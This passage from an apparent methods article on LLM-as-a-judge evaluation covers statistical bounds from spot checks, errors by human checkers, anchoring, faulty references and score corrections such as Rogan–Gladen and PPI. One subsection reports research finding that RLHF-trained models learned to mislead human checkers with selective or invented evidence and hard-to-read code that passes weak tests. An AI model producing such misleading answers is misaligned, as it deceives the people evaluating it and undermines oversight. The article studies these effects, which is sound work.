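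For false acceptance, the prior matters even more because the sample contains so few wrong answers. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, most judges missed more than 75% of the invalid comments. Someone might start from that result and give it the same weight as having seen the judge accept three of four wrong answers. After then seeing the judge reject three out of three wrong answers, they would still expect a false acceptance rate of 3/7, or 43%.

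Starting from a supposedly neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared priors meant to express no opinion. After 20 trials without an event, the upper 95% limit ranged from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on the prior. They recommend stating one's actual expectations instead. They also warn that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in further calculations can mislead. In Casey's case, it made her chance of being ill look like a third of what it was.

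A beta distribution assigns zero probability to an error rate of exactly zero. Someone might instead start with a 50% chance that the judge is perfect and a 50% chance that it errs on 2% of the answers. The probability that it is perfect then rises to 73% after 50 clean random checks and 95% after 149, but no number of clean checks can raise it to 100%.

People can be certain that the judge made no errors on a fixed set of answers only if they check every one and make no mistakes themselves. If they check 900 of 1,000 answers and find no errors, a single error among the 1,000 would have had a 10% chance of being in the unchecked part, and two errors would have had only a 1% chance of both being there. A nearly complete check is therefore much stronger evidence than the rule of three suggests. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglary reports. For new answers of the same kind,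 even a check of all 1,000 that finds no errors leaves an upper bound of 0.3% on the judge's error rate.

### What the bound takes for granted

All these calculations assume that people check a random sample of the verdicts that make up the score. If they skip long answers because those take too long to read, the bound doesn't apply to long answers. If long answers make up a tenth of the benchmark, they could add as much as ten percentage points of error that checking the other answers wouldn't reveal. Checking only the first 50 answers in a file has the same problem, because they may all cover one topic.

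The checks also have to be independent, which they often aren't when several answers belong to the same question. If a reference answer is wrong, the judge may mark all five models' answers to that question incorrectly. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of checks per group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, with 0 for unrelated and 1 for identical. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative. Suppose people check 50 answers, made up of five models' answers to ten questions, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 50 checks are worth about 17, and the upper bound rises from 5.8% to about 16%. If the judge is always right or wrong on all five answers together, they are worth only ten,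 and the bound is 26%.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much such grouping affects benchmark scores. On a set of mathematics problems made from templates, the standard deviation of a 100-problem score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with tasks from 12 software projects, where 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. These figures describe how often models succeeded, and judges' errors may cluster more or less than that. A sample with no errors provides no way to estimate ρ, so it is safest to check only one answer per question.

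A clean result applies only to the judge version, marking prompt and tested models that the sample covered. If someone updates the judge or adds a model to the benchmark, the old checks are at best indirect evidence. Pooling results across models can also hide a problem with one of them. Suppose people check 20 answers from each of five models and find no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is 3.0% for the five models together but 13.9% for each one separately. If a judge errs on 10% of its own answers and never on the others', a sample of this size would still show no errors about 12% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater similarly acknowledge that their check of 200 responses generally included too few from each harm category for reliable estimates by category.

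The judge must also not have been tuned on the checked answers. If researchers revise the marking prompt until the judge agrees with people on 50 answers, that agreement results from the revisions and may not hold on other answers. Trying several prompts and keeping the best has a similar effect. A judge with a 5% error rate passes 50 checks without an error 8% of the time. If ten prompts each have that error rate and their errors are independent, at least one passes 55% of the time. Tuning and testing on separate answers solves this, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, finds that software for building judges rarely keeps the two sets apart.

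The bound also assumes that the human marks are right. If people overlook the judge's mistakes, a sample that contains errors can appear to have none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was, as well as how many patients it covered. The next section discusses mistakes that human checkers miss.

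### How many answers people should check

To plan a check, one can solve the formula for n instead of e. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a limit e₀, people need

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e₀)

clean checks, rounded up. That is 59 for a limit of 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. Carter and Woolson suggest a lower confidence level when a study is only a first screening. At 90%, a limit of 5% takes 45 checks.

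However, a plan that accepts a judge only if the spot check finds no errors can reject a good judge. A judge that errs on only 0.5% of answers has a 47% chance of getting through 149 checks without an error. It is better to plan a larger sample that allows a few errors and then use the general bound.

A spot check meant to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity needs enough correct answers and enough wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then using the judge's apparent error rates to decide which type to check more. In one of their examples, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity accepts 30% of the answers. A 95% interval less than ten percentage points wide around the model's corrected accuracy then requires about 200 human-marked answers, half of them correct and half wrong. Their method also adds one imaginary correct verdict and one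 imaginary mistake to the judge's results on correct answers, and the same to its results on wrong answers. If the check includes three wrong answers and the judge rejects them all, the interval therefore uses a specificity of 4/5 instead of 3/3.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, approaches planning from the precision of the final score. She notes that researchers often check a convenience sample, without justifying its size, and then discard the human marks once agreement looks high enough. In her design, the judge marks all N answers, people mark a random n of them, and the final score uses both sets of marks. The question is how large n must be for the score to be as precise as one based on n* human marks alone. Rearranged, her formula is

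n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)).

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the human marks and predictions of them from the judge's marks. It is 0 if the judge's marks are useless for prediction and 1 if they predict perfectly. With ρ² = 0.70 and 2,000 judge marks, 65 human marks are as good as 200 would be without a judge. Adding more judge marks helps less and less, because n can't fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this case.

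If the judge is more reliable on some kinds of answer than on others, people can check more of the answers it judges less reliably. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.8 for one group of 500 answers and 0.3 for another. Checking 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second gives the same precision as 200 human marks. She compares this total of 94 with a poor allocation that needs 195. But by her formula, checking both groups at the same rate would take only about 102, so her allocation reduces the number of checks only slightly compared with a simple random sample.

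A sample large enough for a precise score can still be too small to include any of the judge's errors. In the example of 1,000 answers, ρ² is about 0.59, so by the formula 94 human marks give the same precision as 200. A random sample of 94 has about a 15% chance of containing none of the judge's errors.

The formula also needs an estimate of ρ², which usually comes from a small pilot study. Kim warns that too high an estimate leads to too few human marks. In the extreme case, the pilot contains no disagreements, so the estimate is 1 and the formula gives zero as the number of human marks needed. With the judge in the example, this would happen in about 36% of pilots with 50 answers. Kim recommends calculating n with a deliberately low value of ρ², or with a range of plausible values.

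## What if the human checkers are wrong too?

The bounds in the previous section hold only if the human checkers recognise the judge's mistakes when they see them. If they overlook some, a sample that contains mistakes can appear to have none.

Suppose the judge errs on a share e of the answers, and checkers notice a share d of those errors. A random check then turns up an error with probability d × e instead of e, so the upper bound after n clean checks becomes

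e = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d.

| Share of the judge's errors that checkers notice | 95% upper bound after 100 clean checks |
|---|---|
| All | 3.0% |
| 80% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 35% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 14.8% |
| None | No bound |

If checkers notice only half of the judge's errors, 100 checks that find no errors put the upper bound on the judge's error rate at about 6%, instead of the 3% that would apply if they noticed every error. In most spot checks, nobody has measured what share of errors the checkers notice, so the true bound is unknown.

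A tired checker may overlook a mistake that a second person would catch. But if the checkers share the judge's false belief that the atmosphere of Venus is mostly nitrogen, they will approve that mistake every time. Even if they find no errors in a very large sample, that result only limits how common other kinds of error could be.

Checkers can also be wrong when the judge is right, which makes the judge look less accurate than it is. For example, a perfect judge would agree only 84% of the time with a person who marks 84% of answers correctly.

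### Too little knowledge or time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people misjudge answers whose correctness is known. They hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check answers about long reading passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the checkers saw a model's choice and its argument for it. They had three minutes per question and were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests, but were wrong 31% of the time.

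In a pilot study, the programming checkers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark uses about 34. This probably led different checkers to miss the same faults. Two checkers' marks correlated at 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been unrelated, their marks would have correlated at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). Human markers can therefore agree closely, as they did on the fire-safety questions (a kappa of 0.88), and still be wrong.

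Checkers who know the subject do better, though they still make mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, recruited 19 students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. The students judged models' answers to competition problems, and half the answers were wrong. When they saw only the question and the final answer, they were right 83.6% of the time. They had at most four minutes per problem and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator, so a careful checker with both would probably do better. All 19 also caught an obvious error that the researchers had planted to test their attention, but passing such a test doesn't show that a checker can find subtle errors.

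### Persuasive wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If people can't tell when an answer only looks correct, RLHF can reward wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing the same models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, human checkers approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more accurate.

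The researchers then looked only at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading questions, checkers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. With a different training reward, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

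A checker who accepts 65% of wrong answers notices only 35% of them. If the same rate applied to the judge's errors, 100 clean checks would give an upper bound of 8.4% on the judge's error rate. The real figure could be higher, because an answer that has already fooled the judge may also be unusually convincing to people. It could also be lower, because the 65% comes from a test with small models from 2024 and strict time limits.

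Zhu and colleagues provide more recent evidence on whether a model's explanation helps people find its mistakes. Students in their study were right 80.9% of the time when they also saw the explanation and 83.6% of the time when they didn't. Each figure comes from only about 150 judgments, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

For larger comparisons, the researchers used three language models instead of human raters. They looked at wrong answers that these raters had accepted without an explanation. For one small model's answers to school mathematics problems, the raters rejected 72% of these wrong answers after reading the explanation. After the small model had another round of preference training, the raters rejected only 60%. Explanations from more accurate models also tended to be less useful for catching errors. This is weaker evidence than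 a human experiment because people may react differently.

The same study gives a rough idea of whether people and models make the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, and both accepted about half of the answers, kappa between them would be about 0.47 when they saw only the answers and 0.43 when both also read the same explanations. The actual values were 0.48 and 0.50, so there was little sign of shared errors in the first case and a slight sign in the second. The sample of 40 answers is too small to settle the question.

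Deliberate persuasion can also mislead people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people who took a quiz alone answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when other people argued for wrong answers, and fell further when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for them. Models in a benchmark don't usually have instructions to deceive, so the effect in an ordinary spot check may be smaller.

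### Seeing the judge's verdict first

People often stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. This can affect a spot check if the checker sees the judge's verdict before deciding.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested whether seeing a model's suggestions changes the labels people choose, using 410 online workers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Among workers who did not see GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the themes it had suggested. Among workers who saw them, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an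 AI did not prevent the effect.

GPT-4's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that people confirmed with the share of people's labels that it found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Using several checkers didn't help, because they all saw the same suggestions. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Reporting the 38% as agreement between five people would make the labels look more reliable than they were.

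Some of the shift may have been an improvement. Suggestions can help people notice things they would otherwise overlook, and the experiment had no independent correct labels for comparison. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what a text reveals about its speaker, a model correctly labelled the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human annotators had missed. The themes in the vaccination study were also open to interpretation, and anchoring may be weaker when people mark answers right or wrong against a reference.

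Even moderate anchoring would weaken a spot check considerably. Suppose a checker working alone would notice half of the judge's errors, but would miss half of those after seeing the judge's verdicts. The checker then notices only a quarter of the errors, and the bound after 100 clean checks rises to about 12%. Most of the papers in the earlier comparison of spot checks don't report whether checkers saw the verdicts, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement comes from anchoring.

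### When competent people disagree

Sometimes two marks differ and neither is a mistake. The judge on the fire-safety benchmark had to decide whether an answer was "sufficiently comprehensive", and two experts could reasonably disagree about that. If a checker thinks both marks are defensible but has to choose one, the choice depends on whether they tend to be lenient or strict.

Suppose either mark would be defensible for 20 of 100 answers. People forced to choose accept 80% of these, while the judge accepts 20%. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree on an average of 13.6 of the 20 answers. A judge as lenient as the people would disagree with them on an average of 6.4. Its agreement with people would be about seven percentage points higher, although neither judge has made an error.

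Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend asking people for every mark they consider reasonable, or adding a "Maybe" option for cases where both marks are reasonable. They prove that when people must choose one mark, you can't work out from their choices alone how many found both acceptable, even if nobody makes careless mistakes.

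The number of people who mark each answer matters too. In the paper's simulations, a decision based on one person's mark differed from the whole population's on 30% of items. Three marks per item led to a better choice of judge than one, but one mark per item with a "Maybe" option did about as well as three without it. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. The usual validation method sometimes chose a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one the paper's method chose.

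A panel of language models is a poor substitute for these extra human marks. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared 32 models with people on three sets of 1,000 language-inference questions. Each question had labels from 100 people, which showed how opinion was divided. They measured how far the models' mix of labels was from the human mix, then worked out how many randomly chosen people would come equally close.

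If hₗ is the share of people who choose label l, the expected squared error of the mix from m random people is

(1 − Σ hₗ²) / m.

For a question on which people split 60%, 30% and 10%, this is 0.54/m. Averaged over the questions in each set, the 32 models came as close to the human mix as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people would. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models came only as close as 1.5 people would. Two to four additional human markers would therefore show more about how people divide on a question than all 32 models.

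### Faulty reference answers

If the judge and the checker compare answers with the same reference, a mistake in the reference misleads both. Suppose the reference answers to 30 of 1,000 questions are wrong, and the tested model answers 900 questions correctly, including those 30. If both the judge and the checker follow the references, they reject the 30 correct answers. Their agreement is 100%, but the published score is 87% instead of 90%.

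Wrong references can also make a score too high. If the tested model wrote the references, it may repeat its own mistakes on the test. If it gives the same 30 wrong answers, the judge and the checker both accept them. A model with a true score of 90% then gets 93%, and the judge and the checker still agree on every answer.

Comparing several judges with the reference doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that any error in the human reference enters every judge's measured error in the same way:

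measured error = judge's actual error + error in the reference.

The last term is the same for every judge on a given question. When the researchers built the reference from five people's labels instead of 100, the judges' errors looked more alike than they were. On one set, the panel's errors appeared as varied as those of 3.4 people instead of 4.2.

To find a faulty reference, someone has to work out the answer from other evidence, ideally before seeing the reference. An author could do this for a random sample of questions. If all 100 references in a sample were sound, the usual bound would suggest that at most about 3% of the benchmark's references are wrong. This takes much longer than comparing two texts, but each reference needs checking only once, however many models are tested. A later section describes an audit that found faulty references in Omni-MATH-2, a mathematics benchmark.

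### What the remedies cost

Hiding the judge's verdict until the checker has decided has almost no downside. Schroeder and colleagues found that people who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt on average, compared with 54 seconds for those who worked alone. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference, but reviewing was not faster. *WhoSaidIt* kept the benefit of the model's suggestions by revealing them only after the annotators had decided for themselves. An expert then reviewed a subset that focused on disagreements.

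Having an expert review the answers on which a person and the judge disagree can change the agreement figure. Suppose they disagree on 8 of 100 answers, and the expert sides with the judge on five. The judge agreed with the person on 92% of answers before the review and agrees with the final marks on 97% after it. A paper should report both figures, because the second counts all 92 answers on which the person and the judge agreed as correctly marked. The expert should also review some of those 92, since they will include any errors that the person and the judge share.

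Having two people mark every answer independently doubles the marking, and their disagreements then have to be settled. If each notices half of the judge's errors, and their oversights are unrelated, together they notice 75%. The bound after 100 clean checks then falls from 5.9% to 3.9%. If one person instead checked 200 different answers and found no errors, the bound would be lower still, at 3.0%, for the same amount of marking. But a second marker helps to estimate how much the first one misses. If the second finds ten of the judge's errors and the first found six of those, the first notices about 60%. That estimate is too high if the two tend to miss the same errors, as Wen and colleagues' programming checkers apparently did.

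Qualified experts are expensive, but a spot check needs few of them. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgment on a reading question and up to $9 for one on a program. At those rates, checking 100 answers would cost at most $300 for reading questions or $900 for programs, but this would pay only for the time-limited marking that was so often wrong. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit. Wen and colleagues consider this too expensive for large-scale evaluation, though it may be affordable for 100 answers. Experts may still be prone to anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues tested only online workers and leave experts to future research.

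Outside evidence can make up for some missing expertise. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not consistently help their model raters judge answers. Having a stronger model check the factual claims in each explanation and flag the doubtful ones helped more. The raters had accepted some of one small model's wrong answers when they saw no explanation. They rejected 29% of these after reading the original explanations and 51% after reading the flagged ones. The stronger model can also make mistakes, so human checkers would be safer using the sources themselves.

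A "cannot tell" option keeps guesses out of the human marks, but leaves fewer marks to use. If people can't decide on 10 of 100 answers and find no errors by the judge in the other 90, the upper bound on the judge's error rate is 3.3% for answers of the kind people can decide. If all ten undecided answers counted as errors by the judge, the bound for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. Separate options for "I don't know" and "both marks are defensible" help because the two cases need different fixes. An expert can often settle an answer marked "I don't know", while one with two defensible marks needs a clearer marking rule or a score that shows how much depends on the contested answers.

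## How far can the remaining error move a score or a ranking?

The judge's undetected mistakes can move a score in either direction, because false acceptances raise it and wrong rejections lower it. If θ is the model's true accuracy, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, the benchmark will on average report

expected score = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀).

The first term is the share of answers that are right and accepted by the judge, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. In the example of 1,000 answers, the sum is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97.

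### Too high or too low

The score is too high if the judge accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. A weak model gives more wrong answers, so the same judge can overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true accuracy is

(1 − q₀) / ((1 − q₀) + (1 − q₁)).

A judge's wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out at one level of true accuracy, the break-even point. The score is too high for models below this level and too low for models above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, which puts the break-even point at 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%, and one with 90% would score 84%.

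A judge that never rejects a right answer has a break-even point of 100%, so it can only make scores too high. When GPT-4o marked its own fire-safety answers, it accepted about 3% of the wrong ones and rejected 15% of the right ones. That puts its break-even point at about 18%, and its score is too low for any true accuracy above that.

A score can also be nearly exact even when the judge makes many mistakes. If the judge in the example of 1,000 answers also rejected 2% of the right answers, it would wrongly accept 20 answers and wrongly reject 19, giving a score of 95.1% instead of the true 95%. The same judge's score would be further off for a weaker model.

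The formula can also be written as

expected score = (1 − q₀) + J × θ, where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1.

J is Youden's J, a standard summary of how good a test is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the published gap between them is on average J times the true gap. With J = 0.6, as in Lee and colleagues' example, a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. The order stays the same, so a judge can systematically reverse a ranking only if its error rates differ between models.

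### When failures are rare

In the example of 1,000 answers, the model fails on 5% of the questions and the benchmark reports 3%. This two-point error is small relative to the model's 95% accuracy, but it makes the reported failure rate two fifths too low.

The judge would miss the same share of a weak model's wrong answers. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would accept 200 of them and report a score of 70% instead of 50%. That error would be easy to find, because a random check of 50 answers would include about ten false acceptances. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, the same check would include one on average. Rare failures also matter more for comparisons, since two strong models differ only in the few questions they get wrong.

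A drop in the judge's specificity can look like an improvement in the model. Suppose a developer retrains the model, and it still fails on 5% of the questions, but its wrong answers are more convincing. If the judge now catches 40% of those wrong answers instead of 60%, the published failure rate falls from 3% to 2%.

Wrong rejections raise the published failure rate, and they can outweigh the missed failures when failures are very rare. If a model fails on 0.5% of the questions and the judge rejects 60% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, the published failure rate is about 1.3%. More than three quarters of the reported failures would be right answers.

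### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A is right on 90% of the questions and model B on 91%. Model A judges both models' answers and accepts every right one. It also accepts 40% of its own wrong answers but only 10% of B's, because it tends to repeat its own mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Wrong answers | 10% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 40% | 10% |
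| Points added to the score | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Published score | 94.0% | 91.9% |

B, the better model, now appears 2.1 points worse than A. If A accepted just over 19% of its own wrong answers, it would score higher than B. At the 40% acceptance rate in the table, B would need a true accuracy above 93.3% to score higher than A.

More questions make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because an ordinary confidence interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for the judge's mistakes. With 2,000 questions, the 95% interval for A's lead would run from about 0.5 to 3.7 points. A spot check might also miss the problem. The judge is right about 97.5% of the time across both models, so a check of 50 random answers from each would find no errors about 8% of the time.

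### Correcting the score

If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. The numerator subtracts 1 − q₀, the score a model would get if all its answers were wrong. Dividing by J then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. In the example of 1,000 answers, this gives (0.97 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.95. In the ranking example, the correction gives 90% for A and 91% for B, provided that each model's score is corrected with the judge's error rates for that model.

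If the checked answers were typical, correcting the fire-safety marks for a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 96.8% raises GPT-4o's published score from 58.97% to about 68%. The number of checked answers is unknown, so we can't calculate a margin of error for the 68%.

Such margins matter because the error rates are estimates. In the ranking example, confirming B's one-point lead with 95% confidence would take about 290 wrong answers from each model, even if the questions were unlimited and sensitivity were known to be 100%. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 2,900 of A's answers and 3,200 of B's.

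### The interval after a clean spot check

A spot check that finds no errors puts both sensitivity and specificity at 100%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then returns the published score unchanged. Lee and colleagues' interval still shows how uncertain this score is, thanks to the imaginary verdicts that it adds. A tilde marks the values adjusted in this way:

θ̃ + d ± z × √(V_p + V₀ + V₁) / (q̃₀ + q̃₁ − 1).

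- **V_p = p̃(1 − p̃) / ñ** is the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions.
- **V₀ = (1 − θ̃)² × q̃₀(1 − q̃₀) / m̃₀** comes from estimating specificity on m₀ wrong answers. Its weight depends on the share of wrong answers in the benchmark.
- **V₁ = θ̃² × q̃₁(1 − q̃₁) / m̃₁** comes from estimating sensitivity on m₁ right answers, and its weight depends on the share of right answers.
- **The division by J** makes the interval wider for a poor judge.
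- **z** is 1.96 for a 95% interval.
- **d** is a small shift of the centre, 2z² × (θ̃ × q̃₁(1 − q̃₁) / m̃₁ − (1 − θ̃) × q̃₀(1 − q̃₀) / m̃₀).

Suppose the judge accepts 970 of 1,000 answers. People check 50 of the 1,000, find 47 right and 3 wrong, and agree with the judge on all 50.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score p̃ | (970 + 1.92) / (1,000 + 3.84) | 0.9682 |
| Adjusted specificity q̃₀ | (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) | 0.8000 |
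| Adjusted sensitivity q̃₁ | (47 + 1) / (47 + 2) | 0.9796 |
| Adjusted J | 0.8000 + 0.9796 − 1 | 0.7796 |
| Corrected accuracy θ̃ | (0.9682 + 0.8000 − 1) / 0.7796 | 0.9854 |
| Shift d | 7.68 × (0.00040 − 0.00047) | −0.0005 |
| Margin | 1.96 × √(0.000031 + 0.000007 + 0.000396) / 0.7796 | 0.0524 |
| Interval | 0.9849 ± 0.0524, cut off at 1 | 0.933 to 1.000 |

Treating the judge as perfect gives an interval from 0.959 to 0.981. Allowing for its possible mistakes makes the interval about three times as wide. With 100 checks that found no judge errors, in the same proportions (94 right and 6 wrong answers), the interval allowing for mistakes would run from 0.947 to 1.000. About 500 such checks would narrow it to 0.957 to 0.981, roughly the interval for a perfect judge.

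Most of the width comes from V₁, the uncertainty about whether the judge rejects right answers. The three wrong answers contribute little because the formula assumes only about 1.5% of all answers are wrong. But this share comes from the judge's own marks, so it would be too low if the judge accepted many wrong answers.

The lower end of 0.933 is therefore not a reliable minimum. The judge had accepted all 47 right answers, so the zero-error bound allows up to 6.2% of accepted answers to be wrong. At that limit, the true accuracy would be 0.97 × 0.938, or 91.0%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, but people had marked 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Those results are little evidence of how well the interval works when a check includes only three wrong answers.

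### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction doesn't use sensitivity and specificity at all. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the judge overrates or underrates the checked answers on average and subtracts this from the published score:

θ̂ = p̂ − average of (judge's mark − human mark).

If people check 100 random answers from the example and find two false acceptances, the corrected score is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95. On the fire-safety questions, the judge accepted 62.1% of the checked answers and people accepted 72.0%. Adding the 9.9-point difference raises the score from 59.0% to 68.9%, which is close to the Rogan–Gladen result.

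A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the judge counts:

θ̂ = h + λ × (p̂ − p̂꜀),

where h is the share of checked answers that people accept and p̂꜀ the share of the same answers that the judge accepts. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge and uses only the human marks. PPI++ picks the λ that should give the most precise result, so a poor judge gets little weight.

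A spot check that finds no judge errors is also a problem for PPI, which, as Arawjo points out, treats 100% agreement as proof of a perfect judge. Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false acceptance and one imaginary wrong rejection to the checked answers. For the 50 clean checks, ordinary PPI with this addition gives an interval from about 0.92 to 1.00, slightly more cautious than Lee and colleagues' interval.

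### Which correction to trust

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue for PPI++ and prove that in large samples even ordinary PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on votes from the website Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. They compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random tenth of the votes formed the calibration set.

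The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, and the judges were poor. J was only 0.14 in three of the six combinations, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies any random error by about seven. Even the PPI++ intervals were wider than the usual formula would give for the 41 to 49 human votes in the calibration set alone, which is about 24 to 26 points.

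Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan–Gladen can be less precise, but defend it because it still works when the calibration set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the benchmark. In a calibration set of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the judge from the example would accept 20 of the wrong ones. PPI treats this as 20 errors in 100 answers, so it subtracts 20 points from the published 97% and returns 77%. Rogan–Gladen uses the false acceptance rate, 20 out of 50 or 40%, and returns the correct 95%.

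The choice between PPI and Rogan–Gladen depends on how people selected the answers they marked. PPI needs a random sample of the tested model's answers, or weights that correct for uneven sampling. Rogan–Gladen can use a sample with extra wrong answers, but it assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the sample and on the benchmark. For an ordinary random spot check, the case for PPI++ is stronger. Both methods correct the score towards the human marks, so any mistakes in those marks remain.

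Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge and simply average the human marks. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than that average, given the same number of human marks. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the correction is more precise only for models with a true accuracy between about 6% and 94%, even with unlimited judge marks. If both are below about 85%, it is never more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the correction the better choice.

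Other methods also use the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes them in a maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the accuracy that best explains all the marks. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them to adjust the threshold in a hypothesis test. Estimating the error rates from a small sample makes this test perform significantly worse than it would with exact rates.

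### When a correction makes the comparison worse

Marking a separate calibration set for every model is expensive, so it is tempting to estimate the judge's error rates once and use them for all models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this is risky. If two models share the same error rates, most of the Rogan–Gladen formula cancels out when one subtracts their scores:

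corrected gap = published gap / J.

If the correction uses the same error rates for both models and J is positive, it can't change which model is ahead. If the judge has reversed the order, the correction widens the false gap. In the ranking example, correcting both models with the judge's error rates on A's answers would increase A's false lead from 2.1 to 3.5 points. PPI has the same problem, because adapting it to a shared calibration set turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

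Fiedler found such a case with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true marks. A third of the 717 questions formed the calibration set.

Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated gap in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

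| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate marks for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

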